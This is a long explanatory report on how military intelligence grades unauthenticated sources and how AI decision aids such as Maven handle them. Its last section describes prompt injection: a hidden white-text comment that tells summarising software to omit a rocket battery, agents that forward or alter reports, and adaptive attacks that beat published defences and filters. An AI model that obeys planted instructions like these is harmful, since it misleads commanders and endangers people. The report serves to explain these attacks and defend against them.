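Bradley also credited closely coordinated intelligence with making possible the April rescue of an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines. An intelligence official said operators could now draw on dozens of data sources, if not thousands, in a picture that updates every 15 minutes. The rescue is evidence that combining intelligence sources can be useful, but neither man said whether the enemy had tried to deceive the rescuers.

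Few weapons may be exposed to this kind of deception so far. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Bradley said in May that very few battlefield systems, if any, were using "true AI at the edge", meaning on the equipment in the field. That remark did not cover headquarters software. In August he said the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents. He expected such attacks but did not say any had happened.

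## How analysts grade sources they cannot authenticate

Intelligence staffs grade reports from sources they cannot authenticate. The allied army's summary of the enemy on the far bank, for example, names no sources. Suppose it rests on a villager who told an informant that he had seen tanks under the trees. The villager has no key or printed table to authenticate himself with, and even if the brigade could prove who he was, it would not know whether he was right about the tanks.

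### A letter for the source, a number for the item

The British Admiralty's intelligence division devised the usual scheme for grading intelligence in the Second World War, and NATO forces still use it. An officer gives the source a letter, based mainly on its record, and gives the item of information a number for how likely it is to be true. The meanings of the letters and numbers below follow NATO's 2003 standard.

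| Source | Meaning | Item | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: a different source has reported the same thing |
| B | Usually reliable: a good record, with some doubt in this case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports support it but may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but it fits the known pattern |
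| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with the known pattern |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or the known pattern |
| F | Cannot be judged: no record | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The allied officer who writes up the villager's story has used the informant for two years. Most of the informant's reports have proved right, so the officer grades him B. Nobody else has reported tanks under those trees, but enemy armour has been moving towards the river all week, so the officer grades the item 3 and sends the report out as B3.

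The letter is questionable because it grades the informant, who didn't see any tanks. The villager says he saw them, but the officer knows nothing about him, so the only eyewitness would be graded F. The scheme allows one letter for this chain of two people, and it should have gone to the villager.

If the brigade's drone then detects warm engines under the same trees, the number rises to 1. The same would happen if the enemy had put heaters in dummy tanks. The letter is useful only if the report came from that source, because an enemy who takes over the informant's messaging account can send reports that carry the informant's B rating.

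### How officers use the grades

Under NATO doctrine, officers rate the source's reliability (the letter) independently of the information's credibility (the number). An improbable claim from a trusted source is graded A5, while an unreliable source's claim is graded E1 if other sources have confirmed it.

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace reported on a US Army field exercise that used an early computer system for battlefield reports. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises their findings. Officers had graded fewer than half of the reports. Of the grades they gave, 87 per cent paired a reliability letter with the accuracy number at the same position on its scale, such as A with 1 or B with 2, and 74 per cent were B2.

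Some matching between the letter and the number is reasonable, because reliable sources send true reports more often. But in a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about one time in seven for the letter and about half the time for the number. A flow chart of simple questions didn't help them.

Samet tested 37 Army captains near the end of their intelligence training, in two sessions two weeks apart. He asked them to imagine that the enemy would attack one of two camps, with a report graded A3 naming one camp and a report graded C1 naming the other. Across 100 such pairs, the captains chose the camp named in the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. When he told them one half of a grade and asked them to guess the other half, 27 of the 37 expected it to match.

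That expectation can lead to double counting. If an officer grades an item 2 because its source is graded B, a reader who uses both grades counts the source's reputation twice.

The captains also gave each code a probability. They largely agreed on the order of the codes, but not on the numbers. The average was 96 per cent for A1 and 14 per cent for E5. Individual answers for E1 ranged from about 33 to 100 per cent, and those for "possibly true" on its own ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. If an officer uses "possibly true" to mean 40 per cent and a reader takes it to mean 80, the odds they assign differ by a factor of six.

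More recently, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts judged codes without seeing any report. They thought an E1 report slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5, but called the A5 more trustworthy, so their preference depended on how the question was worded. Their estimates of accuracy best predicted whether they would use a report. 175 members of the public, few of whom had seen the scales before, gave broadly similar answers. Analysts might do better with a real report, since they could also judge its content.

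An earlier experiment suggested that analysts are least consistent about codes whose two halves conflict. That pattern disappeared when researchers scored the same answers by a different rule, so it is not a strong argument against the scheme.

### Numbers in place of letters

Irwin and Mandel argued in 2019 that scales of this kind hide subjective judgment when they should guide it. They wanted officers to state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, discuss that estimate with the analysts who will use it, and revise it as more information arrives. They also listed questions for evaluators to work through.

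Samet had already suggested a single number that would reflect everything known about a report, including the source's record, and 21 of his 37 captains favoured a single scale. A single scale would remove the confusion over "possibly true". But if the source later turns out to be a liar, the staff have to remove whatever relied on his word, and they can't do that if somebody has blended his reliability into one number. Keeping a separate record of the source seems worthwhile, even if the A to F letters are a poor way to do it.

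Benjamin Icard has proposed nine categories that combine the type of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with the truth of the content (true, indeterminate or false). They would distinguish a villager who mistakes a tractor for a tank from one who is lying. The letter grades now in use measure only a source's past success, so the Germans could reasonably have given a high grade to Garbo, a double agent in Britain who they believed was working for them.

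### How far a report should move the odds

To know how much a report should change his mind, a commander needs its likelihood ratio, which the grade does not provide. The ratio is how many times more likely the report is to appear if its claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, he multiplies his prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

Suppose the brigade's staff think there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a tank battalion is covering the crossing. The informant goes to look and reports fuel trucks. The chance of fuel trucks being there is 87.5 per cent if the battalion is there and 12.5 per cent if it isn't, so actual fuel trucks would be seven times more likely with a battalion than without one.

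The staff have only the informant's word for the trucks. Schum and Kelly (1973) worked out how to combine the significance of an event with the reliability of the sources who report it, whether those sources agree or conflict. If this informant is right nine times in ten, both when there are trucks and when there are none, the chance that he reports them is:

- with a battalion: 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80
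- without one: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.20

His report is therefore four times as likely if the battalion is there as if it is not. A 10 per cent error rate reduces this ratio from seven to four.

| What the staff receive | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A second, independent report of the same weight | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A copy of the first report instead | 1 to 1 | 50% |
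| Five copies of one report, wrongly counted as independent | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

A copy adds no more evidence than a second display of the drone's satellite position would. The mistake in the last row can happen without an enemy causing it, if an allied summary, a news agency and three social media accounts all repeat one man's story and none of them mentions him.

Now suppose an enemy wants the brigade to believe that the battalion exists. When there is no battalion and the report would not otherwise appear, he plants the report in half of those cases. The chance of seeing the report when there is no battalion rises from 20 per cent to 20 + ½ × 80 = 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, so the report now raises the probability only from 20 to 25 per cent.

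If the enemy plants the report three-quarters of the time, the ratio is 1 and the report is not evidence either way. If he plants it more often than that, the report makes it less likely that the battalion is there. The staff can't look up how often an enemy plants reports, so they have to estimate it from how much he would gain if they believed this one and how easily he could reach the source. The informant's good record does little to rule out a planted report, because a deceiver would prefer to use a source the brigade trusts.

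The Admiralty number is not a substitute for the likelihood ratio. In the Army manual that Samet's captains used, it is a rating of how likely the reported fact is, given all other available information. A program that treats a rating of 2 as new evidence and adds it to that other information counts that information twice.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks. The Germans shared the information with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost a hundred reports from him, under the code name Curveball, between January 2000 and September 2001.

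All of those reports depended on one man's honesty, so having more of them was not better evidence that he was honest. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him, and the Americans worked largely from reports of what he had said. His account was detailed and technically plausible. It also fitted what analysts already believed about Iraq, which counts toward a better credibility rating on the Admiralty scale.

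Satellite pictures contradicted Curveball by showing a wall at a site where he had said the trucks drove in and out. Analysts thought the Iraqis might have put it up to deceive them. Iraq's history of concealment gave that idea some basis, but the explanation also allowed analysts to accept his account despite the evidence against it.

In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council about the mobile factories and cited four sources. One was Curveball, and another was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had issued a warning about him but had not recalled his original report, so analysts kept using it.

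The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that almost all the intelligence on the mobile factories had come from Curveball, and that he had made it up. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied. Authenticating the source would not have helped, since the Germans knew who was talking to them.

### Showing where a claim came from

US intelligence agencies share a directive on sourcing, ICD 206. *Show Your Work*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, explains that the directive's aims include helping readers judge the quality and scope of the sources behind an analysis. The directive also requires enough information for readers to retrieve the original sources. Readers can then check whether the analyst understood a source correctly and whether several footnotes lead back to the same person.

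A separate standard covers citations of open-source material. According to *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a blog post by Babel Street, which sells intelligence software, a citation must include the author, title, date and web address. It must also include a source descriptor, a short written description of anything that affects the source's quality or credibility.

For the video of the destroyed bridge, a descriptor might read: "Account opened last month, no earlier posts from this district, location matches older pictures of the bridge, date of filming unknown." This is far more useful than F3 because the staff can see from it what to check next. Whoever cites the video's web address should also save a copy, because the account's owner can delete or replace the video.

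Even trained raters often disagree when they score an intelligence report against analytic standards, although the average of three or more raters' scores is much more consistent. Using software to write the reports makes it harder to check them against these standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing proposed research on how to verify that a language model's summary is objective, free of political considerations and traceable to its sources.

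### Grading with a language model

A model could grade thousands of reports that no officer has time to read. Public tests so far have covered parts of that job:

- Quattrociocchi (2025) compared three models' ratings of news outlets with structured human ratings. The models also had to give each outlet a political label and supply keywords to explain their verdict. This is closest to the Admiralty letter, although an outlet's general reputation may be a poor guide to a single story.
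- Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested whether 13 models could find and categorise the sources quoted in 43 news articles. Trained students had marked 645 attributions for comparison. A grader needs this skill to notice that two articles quote the same man.
- At the US Army's research laboratory, Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues studied whether models notice when a source's credibility changes over time. A source with a long good record may start to lie, and an old B would then be dangerous.

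A model that did well on all three could still grade sources badly, because rating outlets or finding quotations does not require it to estimate how often an enemy plants reports.

Whether a person or a model assigns the grade, it loses most of its meaning once software separates it from its basis. A system that stores graded reports would have to keep:

- the original report, next to any translation or summary;
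- a stable identifier for whoever made the observation and for everyone who passed it on;
- the letter and the number separately, with the grader, the date and the definitions used;
- the other reports that the grader treated as confirmation;
- every later correction or withdrawal, linked to each assessment that used the report.

The identifiers are the hardest to get, because agencies protect their sources. A code number that doesn't reveal a name would let the brigade see that two reports came from the same villager. But if two allied armies are each paying him and list him under different numbers, only somebody with access to both lists could find out that he is the same person.

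## What AI decision aids take in and how they process it

Suppose the allied summary reaches the brigade's decision aid with the grade B3 and a code number for the villager who saw the tanks. The staff may or may not see those details, depending on how the software handles them. The best documented decision aid is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

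### The Maven Smart System

Maven puts data from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, counts 179 sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts review the labels. A user can choose a target, compare nearby aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Language models answer questions about documents users upload and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

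The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands a month later (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff no longer have to move detections from one system to another by hand, which removes a source of mistakes. But they have fewer chances to notice that two systems disagree. Officers recognised the false missile warning of 1979 by noticing such a disagreement.

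Information about Maven's use in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, comes partly from officials and partly from the press. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a public statement by Admiral Brad Cooper that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans will always decide what to shoot.

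The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Maven used, is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents.

Most published measurements of Maven concern speed. In exercises, about 20 soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. There is less evidence about accuracy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm.

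### Army networks, chatbots and foreign systems

The US Army is building a separate system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers in one interface (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). The applications draw on a common data layer. The weapons company Anduril leads work on the layer, with Palantir as a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). In September 2026, III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

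With a shared data layer, a wrong position for the brigade's drone would appear in the map, the planning tool and the artillery application at once. During tests in July, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards also gave them a copy that a bad update couldn't change.

Staff also use general chatbots. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models for unclassified work. Claude was the first leading model on classified networks, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the Pentagon reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google. A chatbot works from whatever a user types or attaches, so an officer who pastes in one paragraph of a report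 can easily leave out the report's grade and date.

Outside the United States, official information is thinner:

- **Israel.** The army acknowledged in 2023 that it used a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to be militants. The army called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. Five people told the Washington Post that Israel also uses Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
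- **Ukraine.** The defence ministry runs Delta, which shows reports from drones, satellites, sensors and units on a shared digital map.
- **China and Russia.** Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Chinese experiments with decision aids at both strategic and tactical level, and name no Russian system alongside them. Too little is public to tell how either country's software would treat a doubtful report.

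### One report from the river to the commander

Suppose the villager sees the tanks at 8 p.m. and the allied summary reaches the brigade at 2 a.m., two hours before the column is due to leave. Palantir and the Pentagon have published little about how Maven handles source grades, so the table shows how the report would move through a typical design.

| Step | What it adds | What it may discard | Grade, time and origin |
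|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Record number, arrival time, security marking | Header fields that the importer doesn't recognise | All survive if the database has a place for them |
| Parsing and translation | Separate fields for object, number and place | Hedges such as "what looked like tanks" | The arrival time may replace the time of the sighting |
| Matching | A link to a known unit and a map position | Other units and places that would fit | The software's guess sits beside the officer's facts |
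| Fusion | One map symbol for several reports | Disagreements between the reports | One confidence figure may replace all the grades |
| Storage | An index and perhaps a history of changes | Earlier versions, if new data overwrites them | A later correction may not reach every copy |
| Retrieval | Passages that resemble the user's question | The rest of each document | A grade in the header may stay behind |
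| Summary | A short answer in plain language | Detail and minority reports | They survive only if the summary includes them |
| Recommendation | A ranked list of routes and times | The evidence behind the ranking | The staff may see a route and nothing about the villager |

If the map shows the time of arrival, six-hour-old tanks look new. At 20 kilometres an hour they could be 120 kilometres away.

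When software matches a report to a known place and unit, it can present two guesses as fact. For example, a villager might report tanks in the wood by the mill when there are two mills. The software gives the northern mill a 70 per cent chance of being the right one, and gives a 60 per cent chance that the tanks belong to a particular battalion. The map then shows that battalion by name at an exact position. Even if the villager was right about the tanks, the chance that both guesses are right is only 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), assuming they are independent.

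Retrieval, which fetches stored documents for a language model to use in its answer, can separate a claim from its grade. The software usually splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an officer asks about armour near the crossing, the software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The sentence about tanks will match well, but the header containing its grade, B3, may not.

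A withdrawal notice is even easier to miss. A line such as "Report 417 is withdrawn" mentions neither tanks nor the river, so the search may return the report without the notice that cancels it. American analysts made a similar mistake before the Iraq war, when they kept using a fabricator's report because nobody had recalled it. Designers can prevent this by removing withdrawn reports from the index, if someone has recorded the withdrawal under the right report number.

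Data platforms can also link each result to the records behind it. The link helps the brigade only if it has permission to open the allied record and someone opens it before 4 a.m.

### Where secret and public data meet

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a decision aid may take in sensor reports, unit positions, intelligence reports, orders and planning documents, as well as social media feeds, commercial data and military chat. All of these can go into the same database, so the division's signed order may be stored alongside the video of the bridge.

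Public and commercial data first mixes with secret data when staff bring it onto a classified network. Equipment at the boundary can check a file's type and scan it for malicious code, but these checks would not catch a false video of a bridge, because it is still a valid video file. Fusion then combines the imported data with secret reports. The resulting document normally takes the highest classification of anything in it, which controls who may read it but does not indicate whether its contents are true. A social media rumour can therefore reappear in a paper marked Secret.

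Maven has a tool that helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners and automatically sends what they are allowed to release. Before sharing a report, an army often removes details that could expose its source. If the ally sends back its own summary without those details, the aid may count it as confirmation of the original report.

### How software represents trust

A decision aid usually combines several kinds of software, and each treats a doubtful input differently. A rule-based tracker, which follows an object from one sensor report to the next, represents trust as an expected error. A common method is:

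new position = old estimate + K × (reported position − old estimate)

K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the square of the expected error in the old estimate, and R is the square of the expected error in the new report. Suppose the tracker estimates that a vehicle is 4.0 kilometres along a road, give or take 0.2, and a sensor reports 4.4. If the sensor's expected error is 0.1 kilometres, K is 0.8 and the estimate moves to 4.32. If the expected error is 0.8 kilometres, K is only 0.06 and the estimate moves to 4.02. An engineer can inspect and change P and R, but they describe measurement error, not the chance that an enemy sent the report.

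A recognition model produces a score for each label it knows, and usually converts the scores into percentages:

share for one label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

If an image classifier scores a picture 4 for a tank, 2 for a truck and 1 for a car, the softmax function converts the tank's score to 84 per cent. That figure depends only on the pixels, so it would be the same whether the picture came from the brigade's own drone this morning or from an unknown account that copied it years ago. A good inflatable dummy could score just as highly, so the figure is not the probability that a tank is really there.

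A language model usually receives a report's source grade, date and claim as text in one sequence, with no separate number for trust in the source. It may write more cautiously about a report marked E5, but no fixed rule determines how much the grade affects the answer, and rewording the question can change that effect. The model also does not reliably distinguish the instructions it is given from instructions inside a document, so an attacker can influence it by planting text there. Having ordinary software copy the grade from the database and print it beside each claim is safer than relying on the model to mention it.

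### The Army's warning about its own prototype

Even a well-designed record is unreliable if too many people can change it. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo recommending that the Army treat the system as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives his main reasons:

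- any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need;
- the system kept no log of what users did;
- some outside companies' applications had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that the Army still had to assess.

Suppose somebody with a login changed the villager's report from four tanks to forty. The allied army's signature would expose the change only if the system had kept the signed original and someone checked it again. Without a log, nobody could trace the change to a user. Chiulli described weaknesses but did not report that an enemy had used them.

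Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security problems. The Army told Breaking Defense that it had mitigated several of the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

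In August 2026, Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it. These measures address the unreviewed applications, but would not by themselves stop an authorised user from altering a report.

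### Strikes that followed out-of-date records

On 28 February 2026, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its investigation as of 23 October, so the explanation that follows comes from press reports, many based on unnamed officials.

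The United States had listed the site as a military facility. According to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), also summarising American reporting, noted that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

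The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for the target database. If that finding is right, checking the sender would not have helped.

AI's role in the strike is not established. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much. Both accounts could be right, because software that recommends targets from a list can pass on people's mistakes in that list.

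Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, according to CCTV's summary. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not claim to provide.

A better documented case predates all of these systems. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had got its location wrong. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

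Some targeting specialists want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. This check might have saved the school in Minab, which had its own website, but it would also give an enemy a reason to list a missile depot as a school on those services.

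## Instructions hidden in reports and web pages

Suppose the brigade's decision aid also summarises public web pages about the far bank of the river. A football club there correctly reports that it has cancelled Saturday's match because a rocket battery has parked on the pitch. Someone working for the enemy adds a comment to the page in white text on a white background, instructing any software that summarises the page to leave out the battery. The aid's language model follows this instruction, so the staff read that the match was cancelled but don't learn about the battery.

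Prompt injection is text in a document or message that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. It doesn't need false information. In this case, the page belongs to the club, the post is current and the battery is there. Of the five questions to ask of a message, the problem shows up only under the one about authority, because the commenter had no right to instruct the brigade's software. A comment falsely claiming that the battery had left would not be prompt injection, because it would contain no instruction.

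### One stream of text

When an officer asks for a summary, the software assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request and the retrieved pages. The software converts the prompt into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next. Labels can show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in a web page from affecting the answer in the same way as the officer's request.

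In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box on a web page, and a badly written site runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. They can't do the same with a language model, because it has no separate input for commands.

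### How it differs from a false radio call

Prompt injection resembles imitative deception, because in both cases the recipient acts on an outsider's words as if they came from his own side. The caller who stopped the airstrike in Ninh Thuan needed a radio on the right frequency, a plausible identity and good timing, whereas the commenter only needs to post on a page that the aid will read. He can write the comment weeks in advance without access to a military network, and it may work on every headquarters whose software reads the page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a similar example, in which one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

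A challenge, the usual defence against a false caller, doesn't work here because there is no claimed identity to check and nobody to reply. A digital signature doesn't help either, since a genuine document can contain an injected instruction. If the allied army quotes the whole football page in its signed summary, the comment reaches the brigade under a valid signature.

### A bad summary or a bad action

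If the aid only writes summaries, the injection can at most make one misleading. An officer who opened the football page would see the battery at once, but the summary gives him no reason to open it.

An injection can do more damage when the AI system is an agent, meaning that it takes actions with tools as well as producing text. An agent that can send messages might forward the allied report about the villager to an outside address, and one that can change records might alter the report. It would act from the brigade's own account, so anyone who checked the sender would find a genuine account. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyber unit, told Defense News that such an attack was "like having a spy in your ranks".

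### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

In a fixed test, researchers write a list of attacks once and try it on each new model. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, recount that by mid-2025 the fixed attacks in common use no longer worked on leading models. They also describe how, that autumn, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

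An enemy who can't see the brigade's summaries doesn't know whether his comment worked. But if the aid uses a commercial model, he may be able to open an account and practise on the same model. He still wouldn't know how the brigade had set it up, and repeated attempts on the real system would make detection more likely. The risk to a command post is therefore probably higher than fixed tests suggest but lower than the harshest adaptive tests suggest.

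### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. The software might put the football page between labels, or insert a special character between its words, and tell the model to ignore any instructions in the marked text.

Microsoft researchers reported in March 2024 that such marking reduced the success rate of attacks on the GPT models of the time from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. They used fixed attacks, and their method was among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues later tested. Marking takes little effort and makes attacks harder, but it doesn't guarantee protection, because the marks and the instruction to respect them are part of the same stream of text.

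### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text in a web page should not count as an instruction.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. It resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23 per cent. If each hidden attack independently had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, an enemy who made 330 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, and a program could post that many comments in minutes.

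The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from AI companies and from British and American government institutes, report the results. The competition drew 464 participants, who made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and each model failed to resist at least one (Dziemian 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Gray Swan then selected attacks from its competitions to make a fixed outside test for later models. The table compares results on that test with results against stronger attackers.

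| Model and date | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Fixed set of 1,810 | 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Fixed set of 1,804 | 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Attacker trained on the same 40 coding tasks, 200 attempts at each | At least one success in 38 of 40 tasks |
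| Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 | Team of AI agents that adapted, up to 320 attempts at each of 100 tasks | Success in 34 of 100 tasks |

The first two rows don't compare the companies fairly, because the sets of attacks differ slightly. OpenAI also had Astra tested with its safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested Fable without Anthropic's filters for prompt injection. Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest Claude model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

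All the successful attacks in the third row came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate filter against computer hacking had redirected about 64 per cent of the requests to it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter may have redirected the most aggressive attacks and left the newer model with milder ones. A command post would need to know which model answers when a filter intervenes.

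For the fourth row, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off Google's defences outside the model. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes on what had worked. They tried to make the model take random, mostly harmless actions. In one example, a user asked to book a tutor and the attack tried to make the model record a blood pressure reading. The researchers chose such actions because a model may refuse to steal data only when it recognises theft, yet still follow a stranger's instruction to do something else. Leaving a unit out of a summary also looks harmless, so a model's caution about harmful acts may not protect the brigade.

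The attacker's strength made a large difference. When attackers had 150 attempts at each task, Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker models on every task, but resisted a copy of itself on only 87 of 100. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted Gemini 4 Argon on only one task in 100, also with 150 attempts. An army that wants to run a model on its own computers might well choose an open-weight one.

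Better training still helps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes training models to judge whether an instruction in a document is relevant to the user's task. After this training, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92 per cent of the time against one model and 3.75 per cent against another. The football comment might be a hard case for this method, because an instruction about what to include in a summary is relevant to summarising.

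### Filters before and after the model

A filter is a separate program that checks text for injected instructions before the model reads it, or checks the model's output. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Filters trained on examples do better, but mainly against familiar attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model rewrote to get past them. One of the defences, a prompt-injection filter called PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, but 28.0 per cent of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Anthropic's filters reduced the success rate of the strong attacker in the third row of the table from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent of attempts. But with 200 attempts at each task, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks.

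Flagging a suspicious page and showing it to an analyst would be better than discarding it. If the software discards the football page because of the comment, it also loses the report of the battery, which is what the enemy wanted.

Checking a model's output with ordinary code can be more reliable than relying on the model to protect itself, if the code can recognise the forbidden result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets from their instructions. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each answer for the secrets before delivering it let none through in 15,000 attacks.

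That program had a list of what to look for. No such list exists for the facts a summary should contain, but the brigade could use ordinary software to find every unit and weapon named in the source pages and flag any that the summary omits. This would catch the missing battery unless the page described it in words the software didn't recognise.

### Limits on tools

An injected instruction can't make an agent use a tool it doesn't have, no matter how cleverly the attacker words the instruction. If the aid has no way to send messages, for example, the football comment can't make it leak the allied report.

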